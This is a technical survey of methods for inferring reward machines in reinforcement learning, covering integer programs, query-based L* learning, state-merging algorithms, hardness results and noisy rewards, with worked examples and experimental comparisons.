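Furelos-Blanco and colleagues guarantee an automaton with the fewest states. They also add constraints that discard automata differing only in how their states are numbered, without excluding any distinct automaton. Such a constraint could, for example, require that states be numbered in the order in which the data first reach them. Hyde and Santos's rule that j ≥ i also removes duplicates, but it excludes every machine with a loop, including the four-state patrol, which a constraint on numbering alone would have kept.

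In a later doctoral thesis, *Learning and exploiting reward machines for reinforcement learning*, Furelos Blanco lets reward machines call one another like subroutines. Some tasks could be learned in this form but not as an equivalent single machine.

*FORM* reduces the number of states by writing the edge conditions in a richer language, first-order logic. In its test environment, an agent visits coloured checkpoints on a grid. An ordinary reward machine for "visit all the yellow checkpoints" has to track which ones the agent has already visited, so it needs a state for every subset, which is 4 states for two checkpoints and 64 for six. A first-order reward machine needs only one edge, with the condition "all yellow checkpoints visited".

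In one task, the agent had to visit any blue checkpoint, then all the yellow ones, then checkpoint 7, and finally the goal. The first-order learner found the machine, but the learner of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues ran out of time because its machine needed two more states and twice as many edges. The first-order machine for "all yellow" also worked unchanged when the map had four or six yellow checkpoints instead of two.

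Part of this reduction comes from storing memory outside the machine's states. The machine keeps a list of everything the agent has observed since the last change of state, and uses it to check conditions containing "all". To make the task Markov, the agent's own state must include a yes-or-no entry for each yellow checkpoint. Six checkpoints still give 64 combinations, so the agent has no fewer situations to learn about. The number of states in a first-order machine is therefore not comparable with Hyde and Santos's K, which covers all the memory the task needs.

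Each method's guarantee about size holds only if its solver finishes:

| Work | Event labels | Fit to the data | Solver | Guarantee about size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyde and Santos | inferred | every reward | integer program | fewest states, then fewest triggers; in the experiments, only among machines that cannot go back |
| Toro Icarte and colleagues | given | best prediction of the next label | integer program, constraint programming or local search | at most the number of states the user sets |
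| Xu and colleagues | given | every reward | satisfiability solver; state merging in the experiments | fewest states, but not with state merging |
| Christoffersen and colleagues | inferred | errors allowed at a cost | mixed-integer program | best balance of errors and size for the chosen weights |
| Lutz and colleagues | given | number of accepted sequences within bounds | mixed-integer program | fewest states when the user sets both bounds |
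| Furelos-Blanco and colleagues | given | every trace | answer-set learner | fewest states |
| *FORM* | given, with properties such as colour | every trace | answer-set learner | no count comparable with K, since the list of observations also stores memory |

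## Learning the machine while acting

All these searches start from a set of trajectories, which an agent must first collect. In Hyde and Santos's algorithm, ARMDPQ-Learning, the agent collects them while it learns the task. The algorithm runs Q-learning on the abstract product and searches for a new machine whenever the current one turns out to be wrong.

### The loop

The agent begins with a one-state machine, which amounts to assuming that rewards are Markov, and with every Q-value set to 0. It then repeats the following steps:

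1. Play an episode, keeping track of the machine's state and choosing actions from the Q-table, with an occasional random action.
2. If no reward contradicts the machine, update the Q-values and discard the trajectory.
3. If a reward does contradict it, store the trajectory and solve the integer linear program for all the stored trajectories.
4. If there is no solution, add a machine state and solve again, until there is one.
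5. Adopt the new machine and set every Q-value back to 0.

The search never needs to go back to a smaller machine, because the stored data only grow and a size that was too small to fit the earlier data can't fit the larger set.

In the corridor, the agent might first walk straight to the office and earn 0. This is consistent with the one-state machine, so the agent discards the trajectory. Later it passes the coffee machine first and earns 1 for the same move from hall to office. It stores this trajectory, which contains no conflict on its own, so the optimal solution has no triggers and predicts a reward of 1 for any walk to the office. The agent walks straight to the office again, earns 0 and stores that trajectory too. The two stored trajectories now give different rewards for the same move, and explaining both requires a trigger.

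### What the agent throws away

Storing only the trajectories that contradict the current machine keeps the integer linear program small. For a four-state machine that cannot return to an earlier state, the program needs 10 edge variables for every recorded step. If episodes lasted 20 steps, storing 100,000 of them would require 20 million edge variables, while storing 44 would require 8,800.

Discarding a trajectory because it fits the current machine is risky, since it may contradict the next one. Suppose the office gives a reward of 1 for a hot drink and only the coffee room is behind the gate. While the agent still has its one-state machine, it walks from the hall to the gate and back, then continues to the office and receives no reward. This fits the machine, so the agent discards the trajectory. It then fetches coffee and receives 1 at the office, goes straight to the office and receives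 0, and stores both of these trajectories. A trigger on any of the four moves between the hall and the coffee room now fits the stored data. The solver may choose the move from hall to gate, in which case the agent will have to repeat its discarded trip to rule that trigger out.

If episodes have a maximum length, the agent has to solve the program only a finite number of times, because there are finitely many possible trajectories and none can contradict its machine twice: every new machine reproduces all the stored trajectories. As long as the agent keeps taking random actions, every trajectory that the environment permits will eventually occur, so the final machine must predict the right rewards for all of them. However, this guarantees little about any particular run, since the number of possible trajectories can be enormous and Hyde and Santos switch off random actions after 90,000 episodes.

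Resetting the Q-values also discards what the agent had learned about getting around the map. The reset is still reasonable, because u₂ may have meant "has passed the gate" in the old machine and mean "has coffee" in the new one. Gaon and Brafman keep past trajectories and replay them through each new automaton so that the Q-values don't start from scratch. In one of their experiments, replaying the latest 50,000 trajectories biased the policy towards the agent's earlier, poorer behaviour. A store of contradictions would be even less representative, because it contains only episodes in which some earlier machine failed.

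An agent that estimates transition probabilities can keep those estimates when the machine changes, because the environment's transitions don't depend on the machine's state. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025) use this fact in an algorithm called QR-Max, presented in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*. On a map with 108 squares, four actions and four machine states, a learner that treats every pair of square and machine state as a separate place must repeatedly sample 1,728 combinations of place and action. QR-Max repeatedly samples only the 432 combinations of square and action, and needs just one observation of each of the 432 combinations of machine state and arrival square. But QR-Max assumes that the agent can see the machine's state, and Trapasso and colleagues leave inferring that state to future work.

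### Officeworld

Hyde and Santos ran ARMDPQ-Learning ten times on each of the four Officeworld tasks. The agent saw only squares, actions and rewards. It took a random action 10% of the time, apart from the higher rate that the coffee task needed before its first conflict. The discount factor was 0.95 and the learning rate 0.1. The table gives approximate averages, with solve times from a 32-core server:

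| Task | States in the true machine | States in the inferred machine | Stored trajectories | Total solve time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Mail | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.6 |
| Coffee and mail | 4 | 3.2 | 39 | 4,200 |
| Patrol | 4 | 4 | 44 | 12,000 |

The agent learned to behave optimally in all four tasks. Its rewards varied widely between runs during the first 20,000 episodes, while it was still trying out wrong machines, and then settled.

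The learner needed very little data for the integer linear program. Even in the patrol task, it stored fewer than one in 2,000 of the 100,000 episodes. Solving the program was the main computational burden. From the coffee task to the patrol task, the number of stored trajectories grew elevenfold, while total solve time grew 120,000-fold, to more than three hours. Solving took an average of about four and a half minutes per stored trajectory in the patrol task, compared with a fraction of a second in the coffee task.

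In the coffee-and-mail task, the agent behaved optimally with machines that had too few states. Hyde and Santos explain that the agent occasionally settled on one order for fetching the two items and never learned about the other. Three states are enough to represent a single order. The machine moves from u₁ to u₂ when the agent gets coffee and from u₂ to u₃ when the agent then gets the mail, and the agent receives the reward for reaching the office in u₃.

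This machine is wrong when the agent fetches the mail first. It stays in u₁ at the mail room, moves to u₂ at the coffee machine and predicts no reward at the office, where the agent would earn 1. As with the untried tea room, an agent that uses the machine has no reason to try this order, and would discover the error only by making the whole trip through random actions. If the coffee-first route is at least as short, the agent's policy is already optimal.

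"Occasionally" seems to be an understatement. No inferred machine should have more than four states, since the true one always fits. If every run ended with three or four, an average of 3.2 means that eight of the ten ended with three. A run could end with a two-state machine that tracks only the mail, but an agent using it would soon arrive at the office with mail and no coffee and earn nothing. In most runs, then, the agent probably had a perfect policy but a machine that wrongly implied that the order of the errands mattered.

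### A comparison with recurrent networks

A deep Q-network replaces the Q-table with a neural network that estimates the value of each action. A recurrent network also passes a set of numbers from each step to the next, and it can learn to store relevant history in them. In their second experiment, Hyde and Santos compared this kind of learned memory with a reward machine's.

An ordinary deep Q-network received both the agent's square and the state of the final machine from the first experiment. Three recurrent networks received only the square. One had a simple design, and the other two used long short-term memory (LSTM) and gated recurrent units (GRU), which control what the network keeps and forgets. The baseline was an ordinary network that also received only the square. Random exploration often failed to reach the sparse rewards, so every tenth trajectory in each network's training was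 optimal.

Over ten trials per task, the network with the machine learned at least as fast as every other network, and its advantage was larger on more complex tasks. In the patrol task, the simple recurrent network did as badly as the baseline, while the LSTM and GRU networks improved slowly. Hyde and Santos suspect that the LSTM and GRU networks did better because they can forget. In the coffee task, the baseline did as well as the rest because the shortest route to the office crosses a coffee square.

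Every network was regularly trained on optimal trajectories, which visit the four patrol locations in the right order, so the recurrent networks' difficulty was in learning what to remember, not simply in never encountering a reward. These trajectories also mean that the experiment cannot show whether a machine helps an agent find its first reward. The comparison leaves out the work of inferring the machine, which for the patrol took a full run of ARMDPQ-Learning, including the 12,000 seconds of solving. The result is evidence that a finished machine is a useful input for a neural network, but it does not show that inferring one is faster than training a recurrent network.

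### Breakfastworld

The third experiment tests the claim that rewards serve as memory. Hyde and Santos designed a small domain called Breakfastworld, in which an agent cooks, eats and leaves. It can cook once and eat an undercooked meal, or cook twice for a better one:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (nothing cooked) | cook | u₂ | −0.1 |
| u₂ (cooked once) | cook | u₃ | −0.3 |
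| u₂ (cooked once) | eat | u₅ | 1 |
| u₃ (cooked twice) | eat | u₄ | 2 |
| u₄ (ate a good meal) | leave | end | total so far |
| u₅ (ate an undercooked meal) | leave | end | total so far |

The total reward is 1.6 after a good meal and 0.9 after an undercooked one. A harder task adds washing up, which carries a larger penalty if the agent has cooked twice.

Each task has a second version in which every reward before the exit is 0, so that only the total remains. Hyde and Santos ran their algorithm ten times on each version. The table gives averages and standard deviations:

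| Task | Rewards | Stored trajectories | Total solve time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, eat, leave | at every step | 6.2 ± 1.1 | 4.4 ± 3.3 |
| Cook, eat, leave | total at the exit | 22.4 ± 8.8 | 1,102.9 ± 1,068.8 |
| With washing up | at every step | 10.8 ± 3.0 | 153.8 ± 197.8 |
| With washing up | total at the exit | none stable | no stable solution in 100,000 |

Whenever the algorithm found a stable solution, the agent behaved optimally and the machine had the right number of states. Step-by-step rewards cut the average solve time for the easier task by a factor of 250. On the harder task, the algorithm found a stable solution in a few minutes with these rewards, but found none in more than 27 hours without them. Solve times varied widely between runs, with standard deviations about as large as the averages, but this variation is far too small to explain the difference the rewards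 made.

### Do rewards serve as memory?

Hyde and Santos say that their learner works with histories of states, actions and rewards, whereas learners of yes-or-no automata use only states and actions. The reward machine never reads the rewards, so someone who knew the machine and the sequence of states and actions could work out every reward. Including rewards in the histories therefore doesn't mean that a reward machine can remember more than a yes-or-no automaton.

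Rewards at each step make the search easier because they help show where the machine changes state. Suppose the agent cooks on two successive steps and earns −0.1 and then −0.3. The machine must change state on the first step, since the same action earned a different reward on the second. If both steps earn 0, the first evidence that cooking twice matters comes at the exit, where the agent earns 1.6 instead of 0.9. The change of state could then have happened at many earlier points, and the learner needs more trajectories to rule out the others. This explains why the version with totals required almost four times as many trajectories.

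More rewards do not always help. If the lobby in the corridor example gave a reward of 0.01 on every second visit, the machine would need four states instead of two, because it would have to track lobby visits as well as the coffee. Hyde and Santos limit their claim to cases in which rewards are less noisy than states and actions.

The experiment is weaker evidence for their other claim, that reward machines suit such tasks better than yes-or-no automata. They represented an automaton learner by changing the rewards instead of running one, reasoning that a learner with a separate automaton for each reward, such as Gaon and Brafman's, cannot use one reward to help explain another. But a real learner of this kind would still receive the rewards for cooking and eating, and could learn a small automaton for each. For instance, an automaton for the −0.3 penalty needs to track little more than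 whether the agent has already cooked. The version with totals removes these easier problems.

An automaton can also take rewards into account if they are part of its input. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* that any reward machine with n states has an equivalent yes-or-no automaton with n + 1 states. The automaton reads pairs of events and rewards, and accepts a sequence if the machine would have produced those rewards. For the coffee task, it would accept "coffee, 0" followed by "office, 1". It would reject "office, 1" at the start of an episode by moving to the extra state, which it never leaves. Breakfastworld compares frequent and infrequent rewards for a single algorithm.

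### Learning by asking questions

ARMDPQ-Learning obtains near misses only when the agent happens to produce them, whereas L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, obtains them by querying a teacher. L* learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query asks for the output on a particular input sequence. An equivalence query proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher either accepts it or gives a sequence on which it is wrong.

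Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, use L* to learn reward machines, with the environment as the teacher. In the coffee task, if the only events were "coffee" and "office", the learner would fill in a table like this one:

| Events so far | Reward if coffee is next | Reward if office is next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| office | 0 | 0 |
| coffee | 0 | 1 |
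| coffee, coffee | 0 | 1 |

Histories with identical rows share a machine state, so the machine has two states. The rows also give its transitions. Going to the office first leaves the row unchanged, so the machine stays in u₁, while getting coffee changes the row, so the machine moves to u₂. To fill in the second row, the agent has to visit the office twice without coffee. L* routinely generates this query, which is one of the trajectories that ruled out wrong triggers in the corridor.

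The agent can answer a membership query only by making the events happen in exactly the right order, which may take many attempts. Rens and Raskin assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities, has a labelling function and can reset the environment. In a later paper with two colleagues, *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, they use the probabilities to plan each attempt. If the best plan succeeds with probability α, n attempts produce the sequence at least once with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.2, twenty attempts are enough about 99% of the time.

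Gaon and Brafman do not assume that the agent knows the probabilities. After a fixed number of failed attempts to produce a requested sequence, their agent records it as unrewarded, which may be wrong. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the agent gives up after 500 episodes but corrects the entry if the sequence occurs later. It also keeps a second Q-table just for queries, with an artificial reward of 1 for each event it produces in the requested order.

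The number of queries depends heavily on the number of possible events. Rens and Raskin cite an upper limit proportional to |I|² + |I|mn², where |I| is the number of events, m the length of the longest counterexample and n the number of machine states. For a four-state machine and counterexamples of 20 steps, the formula gives 2,624 with eight event labels and 46,224 if each of 108 squares is an event. L* is therefore much better suited to learners with labels than to the problem Hyde and Santos address.

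In experiments with labels, Rens and Raskin's agent learned the correct machine in every trial, taking about a second for the cookie task. The later paper's agent made an average of 835 membership queries in a treasure hunt and 6,060 in an office delivery task. In the office task, it found a smaller machine than the one its designers had written, because theirs contained redundant states.

Gaon and Brafman gave their learner no labels. L* did well when the agent only had to choose among a few levers, since the agent could produce any sequence on demand. L* also learned a reward for picking up fruit after two moves to the right. But when the agent had to clean up all the stains on a grid before picking fruit, L* slowly built a large automaton that overfitted the map, and the agent made little progress in 25 million steps. The state included the positions of the stains and the fruit, so many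 events were possible and the agent had few chances to reproduce a given sequence.

Asking questions can speed up learning when labels are available. Xu and colleagues compared their query-based method with the satisfiability-based learner from Xu's earlier paper with Gavran, which, like ARMDPQ-Learning, waits for contradictions. On one office task, the query-based agent reached an optimal policy after about 200,000 steps, while the satisfiability-based learner had not reached one after a million. On the longest task the difference was smaller, at 4.0 million steps against 4.5 million.

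Both approaches handle equivalence queries the same way. The agent cannot confirm from the environment that a machine is correct, so it acts on the machine until a reward contradicts it. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* proves that, with probability 1, such an agent either obtains the long-run average reward that the machine predicts or finds a contradiction. The agent can obtain the predicted reward even if the machine is incorrect. For example, an agent that always fetches coffee before the mail could keep earning what it expects indefinitely. To address this, the paper proposes asking an expert for an achievable average reward. If the machine's best policy earns less than that, the agent acts at random until it finds a contradiction. This would not show that the three-state machine for coffee and mail is incorrect, because that machine's best policy is already optimal.

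In doctoral work completed in 2026, Hyde treats the loop as reward representation learning, a general process in which an agent proposes, tests and refines hypotheses about how rewards depend on history. The machine is then a reusable model of the reward, separate from the environment's dynamics. Hyde argues that because the machine makes predictions at each step, the agent can notice an error immediately, whereas an agent that learns from long-run returns has to work out slowly which steps were responsible. In the gate example, the agent discovers its mistake as soon as it reaches the office and earns nothing, but the misplaced trigger is two moves earlier, and the solver still has to find where it belongs.

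## Running time, and learning by merging states

In Hyde and Santos's experiments, the solver needed a fraction of a second for the coffee task and hours for the patrol. The number of variables grows only in proportion to the number of recorded steps and the square of the number of machine states, K, so it does not explain this difference alone. The number of ways to assign machine states grows exponentially with the number of steps. Even when every trajectory starts in u₁ and each later step starts in the state where the previous one ended, the state after each step is free, which leaves Kᴺ assignments for N steps. With K = 4 and only 20 steps, that is about a trillion.

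Many of these assignments describe the same machine with its states renumbered, and a ten-state machine can have up to 9! = 362,880 such copies. Hyde and Santos's ban on returning to earlier states removes many copies, but it also excludes loops, and some copies remain if the machine branches. In the coffee-and-mail task, for example, "has coffee" and "has mail" can be u₂ and u₃ or the reverse. Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto (2016), in *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification*, remove all the copies and still allow loops. Their constraints number the states in the order in which a systematic search from the initial state first reaches them, with events followed alphabetically, so each machine has one valid numbering.

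Ulyantsev and colleagues also describe an earlier technique that lets the deepening search start at a higher K. If the same continuation earned different rewards after two histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. If every pair in a group of histories differs in this way, K must be at least the size of the group. In the patrol task, a learner with event labels could use the histories "nothing yet", "A", "A, B" and "A, B, C". The continuation "D" earns 1 only after "A, B, C". Among the other three histories, "C, D" earns 1 only after "A, B", and "B, C, D" earns 1 after "A" but not after "nothing yet". If the data contain all these continuations, the search can start at K = 4 instead of 2.

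### Why no fast method is likely

Map colouring shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose an agent has a button for each country on a map and a lever for each border. In every trajectory it presses one button, which gives a reward of 0, and then pulls one lever. The France–Spain lever gives a reward of 1 after the France button and 0 after the Spain button, and the other levers work the same way. The France and Spain buttons must therefore take the machine to different states, while buttons for countries without a common border can lead to the same state. The smallest consistent machine has exactly as many states as the minimum number of colours needed to give neighbouring countries different colours.

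Graph colouring, the general form of this puzzle, is NP-complete. A method that solved it in polynomial time, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The room with levers adapts a proof by Zhang that Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026) review in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*. The machine in this example changes state only when the agent presses a button, so forbidding it to return to earlier states does not make the problem easier.

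Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest consistent automaton is NP-hard. Dumitru and colleagues note that his proof was about a variant of Mealy machines, which emit an output on each transition, as reward machines do. They prove that the problem remains NP-complete for Mealy machines even if the data consist of a single run with two possible inputs and two possible outputs. This result applies directly to Hyde and Santos's general problem, because an environment with one state and two actions can produce any such run. Rewards at every step may help in practice, but the problem is still hard in the worst case.

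Finding a machine that is merely close to the smallest is also hard. Pitt and Warmuth (1993), in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated Within any Polynomial*, proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an automaton with fewer than optᵏ states for any constant k, where opt is the smallest possible number. Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014), in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products*, strengthened this result by proving that it is NP-hard to guarantee a size within a factor of n^(1 − ε) of the smallest for any ε above 0, where n is the size of the data. The prefix-tree machine, which memorises the data, is already within a factor of roughly n, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a much better factor in the worst case.

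Pitt and Warmuth cite an exception, a polynomial-time algorithm by Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin for data that include every sequence of events up to a given length. With four possible events and a maximum length of ten, such data contain more than a million sequences. Angluin showed that the problem becomes NP-hard again if even a small fraction of the sequences is missing.

Minimising triggers is hard even when the number of states is known. In a two-state machine that never returns to u₁, as in the gate example, the solver looks for the smallest set of moves that includes at least one from every rewarded trajectory and none from any unrewarded one. This is a form of the hitting set problem, which is also NP-hard.

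### Merging states

State merging avoids the exponential search by making one decision at a time and never reconsidering it. It begins with the prefix tree, which fits the data but has far too many states, and combines nodes that the data do not tell apart. Von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, describe the usual version, which colours the nodes. Red nodes are states that the algorithm has decided to keep, and blue nodes are their immediate successors. At first only the root is red. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

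1. Take a blue node and compare it with a red one. They are incompatible if the same event earned different rewards at the two nodes.
2. If they are compatible, merge them, along with any nodes that the merge forces together. If an event leads from each node to a successor, the successors must merge too, because a deterministic machine has only one next state. Cancel the whole merge if any of these implied merges brings different rewards together.
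3. If the blue node cannot merge with any red node, colour it red.
4. Stop when no blue nodes remain.

Consider the two corridor trajectories used earlier to illustrate the prefix tree, now with event labels and without the steps on which nothing happened. One agent goes to the office, fetches coffee and returns to the office, earning 0, 0 and 1. The other goes to the office twice and earns nothing. Their tree has five nodes:

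| From node | Event | To node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | office | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | office | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | coffee | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | office | 5 | 1 |

Node 1 is red and node 2 is blue. Going to the office earned 0 from both, so they are compatible. If they merge, "office" would lead from the merged node to both node 2 and node 3, so node 3 has to join too. Node 3 has no recorded steps of its own, so it causes no contradiction. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 become the machine state u₁.

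Node 4 is now blue. Going to the office earned 1 from node 4 and 0 from u₁, so the merge fails and node 4 becomes u₂. Node 5 has no recorded steps and could merge with either state. The algorithm takes the first, u₁.

The result is the two-state coffee machine, except that it returns to u₁ when the agent delivers the coffee. This makes no difference if the episode ends there, but it shows that merging does not minimize the number of triggers. Hyde and Santos's objective would count the return to u₁ as an unnecessary trigger.

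### A timing comparison

Wu and colleagues apply this approach to reward machines in an algorithm called DB-RPNI, based on RPNI, a merging algorithm from 1992. In their machines, event labels change the state, while the reward depends on the current state, observation and action. Two nodes are therefore incompatible if the same observation and action led to different rewards at each. In the worst case, running time grows as T³F, where T is the number of nodes in the tree and F is the largest number of observation–action pairs with a recorded outcome at any node.

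They compared DB-RPNI with Hyde and Santos's integer program on three grids, using traces from an agent that acted at random:

| Grid | Task phases | Traces | Total steps (approximate) | DB-RPNI (seconds) | Integer program (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 275 | 7,300 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 500 | 62,200 | 3.9 | about 5,500 |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 6,000 | 1,550,000 | 56.1 | timed out |

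The number of steps grew about eightfold from the first grid to the second. DB-RPNI took three times as long on the second grid as on the first, and the integer program took a thousand times as long. Both ran in Python on the same laptop processor.

Even so, the comparison is uneven, because DB-RPNI receives event labels and a list of labels, such as "no event", that never change the machine's state. The integer program in its published form receives neither, so it has to consider every observed move as a possible trigger for a state change. Wu and colleagues do not report whether they gave the integer program labels, or which solver they used.

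Merging also suits the amount of data better. Hyde and Santos designed their program for an agent that stores only the trajectories that contradict its current machine, about 44 in the patrol task. If the program received all the traces from the 5 × 5 grid and needed one machine state per phase, it would have about 23 million edge variables, even with the ban on returning to earlier states. Merging handles traces that begin the same way with little computation because they share nodes in the tree.

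The integer program has to prove that no smaller machine fits and that no machine of the same size has fewer triggers, whereas DB-RPNI stops without proving either. The timings are good evidence that merging states is the practical choice for large sets of labelled traces, but they do not show how much of the difference in running time comes from the algorithm rather than the labels.

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that prior knowledge about labels can greatly reduce running time. On a 25 × 25 grid with 10,000 traces, their full method took 4,175 seconds. Without removing the labels known to have no effect, it took 65,728 seconds. With 1,000 traces, the version without this step had not finished after 48 hours.

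### When merging returns the smallest machine

Wu and colleagues prove that DB-RPNI returns the smallest correct machine if the data are "structure complete", which requires that:

- the traces visit every state of the true machine;
- they use every transition;
- whenever two recorded histories lead to different states, the data contain evidence that those states give different rewards for the same observation and action.

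Read literally, the last condition is almost impossible to meet, because trajectories usually have no evidence recorded after their final step. The coffee example doesn't meet it, since nothing follows node 3 and so no reward distinguishes it from node 4, but merging still found the right machine. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that in practice the algorithm needs only enough evidence to prevent incorrect merges.

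Giantamidis and Tripakis give a less demanding condition for Moore machines, whose output depends only on the current state. They take the shortest route to each state and extend it by each possible event. Whenever a shortest route and an extended one lead to different states, the data must show the outputs when both are followed by the shortest continuation that distinguishes the two states. The condition can be met with at most (|Q||I| + 1)(|Q| + 1) traces, where |Q| is the number of states and |I| the number of events. For a four-state machine, the bound is 85 traces with four event labels and 2,165 if each of 108 squares is an event.

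With less complete data, merging still returns a machine that reproduces every recorded reward, but it may be larger than necessary. Suppose a lamp is off when an episode starts. A toggle switch turns it on or off, a master switch turns it on, and leaving the room ends the episode with a reward of 1 if the lamp is on. The true machine has two states. The learner has three trajectories:

| Events | Final reward |
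|---|---|
| leave | 0 |
| master, toggle, leave | 0 |
| toggle, toggle, toggle, leave | 1 |

The node after one toggle cannot merge with the start, because the nodes after two and three toggles would then have to merge with it too, and leaving after three toggles earned 1 instead of 0. The node becomes a new state, u₂. Nothing rules out merging the node after "master" with the start, so the algorithm merges them, as if the master switch had no effect. "Master, toggle" then leads to the same state as "toggle", so u₂ gets a reward of 0 for leaving. This is wrong, because one toggle turns the lamp on. The node after two toggles now cannot merge with either state, because a third toggle would then lead to u₂ and the wrong reward, so the algorithm adds a third state.

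An exact search that allowed loops would find a two-state machine for the same data. Merging would have found the correct machine if the learner had also recorded "toggle, leave" with a reward of 1, because that record would have prevented the bad merge.

The excess can be much larger than one state. In an experiment on the 25 × 25 grid, Wu and colleagues withheld information from a companion automaton that predicts observations. DB-RPNI then returned a reward machine with 218 states from 1,000 traces, but one with 15 states from 10,000. An exact search returns the smallest consistent machine, which can never get smaller when trajectories are added. Most of the 218 states therefore probably came from missing evidence rather than from the task.

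### When an exact solver is worth its cost

An exact solver makes most sense when there are few trajectories. The integer program is then small enough to solve, and merging is least reliable because there is little evidence to rule out a bad merge. An agent that stores only the trajectories that contradict its current reward machine produces a small set like this.

The integer program is also more useful when there are no labels. For the four trajectories from the corridor with a lobby, it needs only one trigger, on entering the coffee cell. Merging can also use raw moves as events, but it puts the change of state elsewhere. The moves recorded from the coffee cell differ from those recorded at the start, so no rewards clash and the algorithm merges the two nodes. If it takes the nodes closest to the root first, its machine changes state only when the agent leaves the coffee cell, which requires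 a separate trigger for each door. This machine reproduces the rewards with two states, but someone using it to work out what the agent had to do would look at the doors instead of the coffee machine.

It is sometimes possible to prove that a machine has the fewest possible states without an exact solver. Merging gives an upper limit on that number, and a group of histories that must all lead to different states gives a lower one. If the limits are equal, as in the coffee example, the merged machine is already the smallest. Otherwise, the solver has to check only the sizes in between. Ulyantsev and colleagues report that Heule and Verwer instead performed several merges and then passed the rest of the problem to an exact solver. This greatly reduces the search, but one bad early merge can make the smallest machine impossible to find.

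## Noisy rewards and hidden environment states

Hyde and Santos's integer linear program assumes that the same history always produces the same reward, and that the agent observes the full state of the environment. Fluctuating prices or faulty sensors break the first assumption, and a door the agent cannot see breaks the second. Noisy rewards can leave the program with no solution. A hidden state can be harder to notice, because the program may find a reward machine that predicts every reward but is useless for choosing actions.

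### One history, two rewards

Suppose the office in the corridor gives a reward of roughly 1 for coffee, but the exact amount varies. Two recorded trajectories both go hall → coffee → hall → office, with final rewards of 0.97 and 1.04. Because their histories are identical, the machine passes through the same states in both, and both final moves use the same edge. An edge can have only one reward, so the machine can't match both values, however many states it has.

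The deepening search would never end, because it would prove that two states are not enough, then three, then four, and so on. Checking for identical histories with different rewards would stop the search, but it would not produce a reward machine.

Noise also makes ARMDPQ-Learning's rule for storing trajectories ineffective. If the payment varies continuously, almost every delivery contradicts the current machine, so the agent stores nearly every successful episode and solves the program again each time. Once the agent has found the best route, it also repeats it, so identical histories become more likely as its performance improves.

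If no history repeats, the program has a solution, but the machine grows with the data. Suppose the agent bumps into the wall beside the coffee machine a different number of times on each of 40 deliveries and earns 40 slightly different rewards. Each move from a given machine state can earn only one reward, so the machine needs 40 states for these deliveries and another for trips without coffee. With 41 states, the program has 861 edge variables for each recorded step instead of 3, even if the machine cannot return to earlier states. The resulting machine links the differences in reward to the number of bumps and provides no basis for predicting the next reward.

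### Mean rewards and a known noise bound

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2022) addresses both problems by giving each transition a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. The machine still changes state deterministically. In the paper's main example, an agent on a grid must collect equipment, mine platinum or gold, and sell the ore at a market while avoiding traps. Platinum sells for between 0.8 and 1.2 and gold for between 0.9 and 1.3, with every price in each range equally likely.

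The learner only has to recover the mean of each reward distribution. Expected return depends only on these means, so two machines with the same means have the same optimal policies. The learner also needs a bound ε on the noise, equal to half the width of the widest reward range, which is 0.2 in the mining task. A machine fits the data if every recorded reward is within ε of the mean the machine assigns to it.

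A set of rewards can share a mean in this sense exactly when the largest and smallest differ by no more than 2ε. The method therefore amounts to a more tolerant definition of a reward conflict, in which two records of the same move conflict only if their rewards are more than 2ε apart. Corazza and colleagues add this requirement to the satisfiability encoding of Xu and colleagues. Hyde and Santos's program could include it too, with a continuous variable μ(s, a, s′, i) for the mean reward of each observed transition from machine state uᵢ. Each recorded step with reward r would need

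r − ε − B(1 − Σⱼ O(m, n, i, j)) ≤ μ(s, a, s′, i) ≤ r + ε + B(1 − Σⱼ O(m, n, i, j))

for every machine state i, where B is the difference between the largest and smallest recorded rewards. The sum is 1 if the step starts in uᵢ, which forces the mean to be within ε of r. Otherwise the inequalities have no effect. They would replace the reward constraint, and with ε = 0 they are equivalent to it.

The disadvantage is that noise can hide real differences. In the mining task, the learner need not give platinum and gold separate machine states until it has recorded a sale of each at prices more than 0.4 apart. Only about 3% of random pairs of sales differ by that much. Until then, the smallest machine treats the two ores as equally valuable.

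The agent could not detect some differences between rewards, however much data it collected. If one reward ranges from 0 to 1 and another from 0.1 to 0.2, then ε is 0.5, and a single mean of 0.5 fits both. Corazza and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that two reward ranges have the same mean whenever both fit inside one interval of width 2ε. They expect many practical tasks to satisfy this assumption.

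Their agent learns the machine while acting. When a reward falls outside the predicted range, the agent stores the trajectory and tries to shift the means without changing the machine's structure. If that fails, it searches for a new machine, starting with one state. It then estimates each mean as the midpoint between the largest and smallest rewards in all past episodes that fit the machine. Using the average instead could leave some of those rewards outside the predicted range. For example, sales at 0.8, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.2 have an average of 1.1, which is 0.3 from the lowest. Their midpoint is 1.0, which is within 0.2 of them all. The midpoint suits symmetric noise, and a variant uses averages for asymmetric noise.

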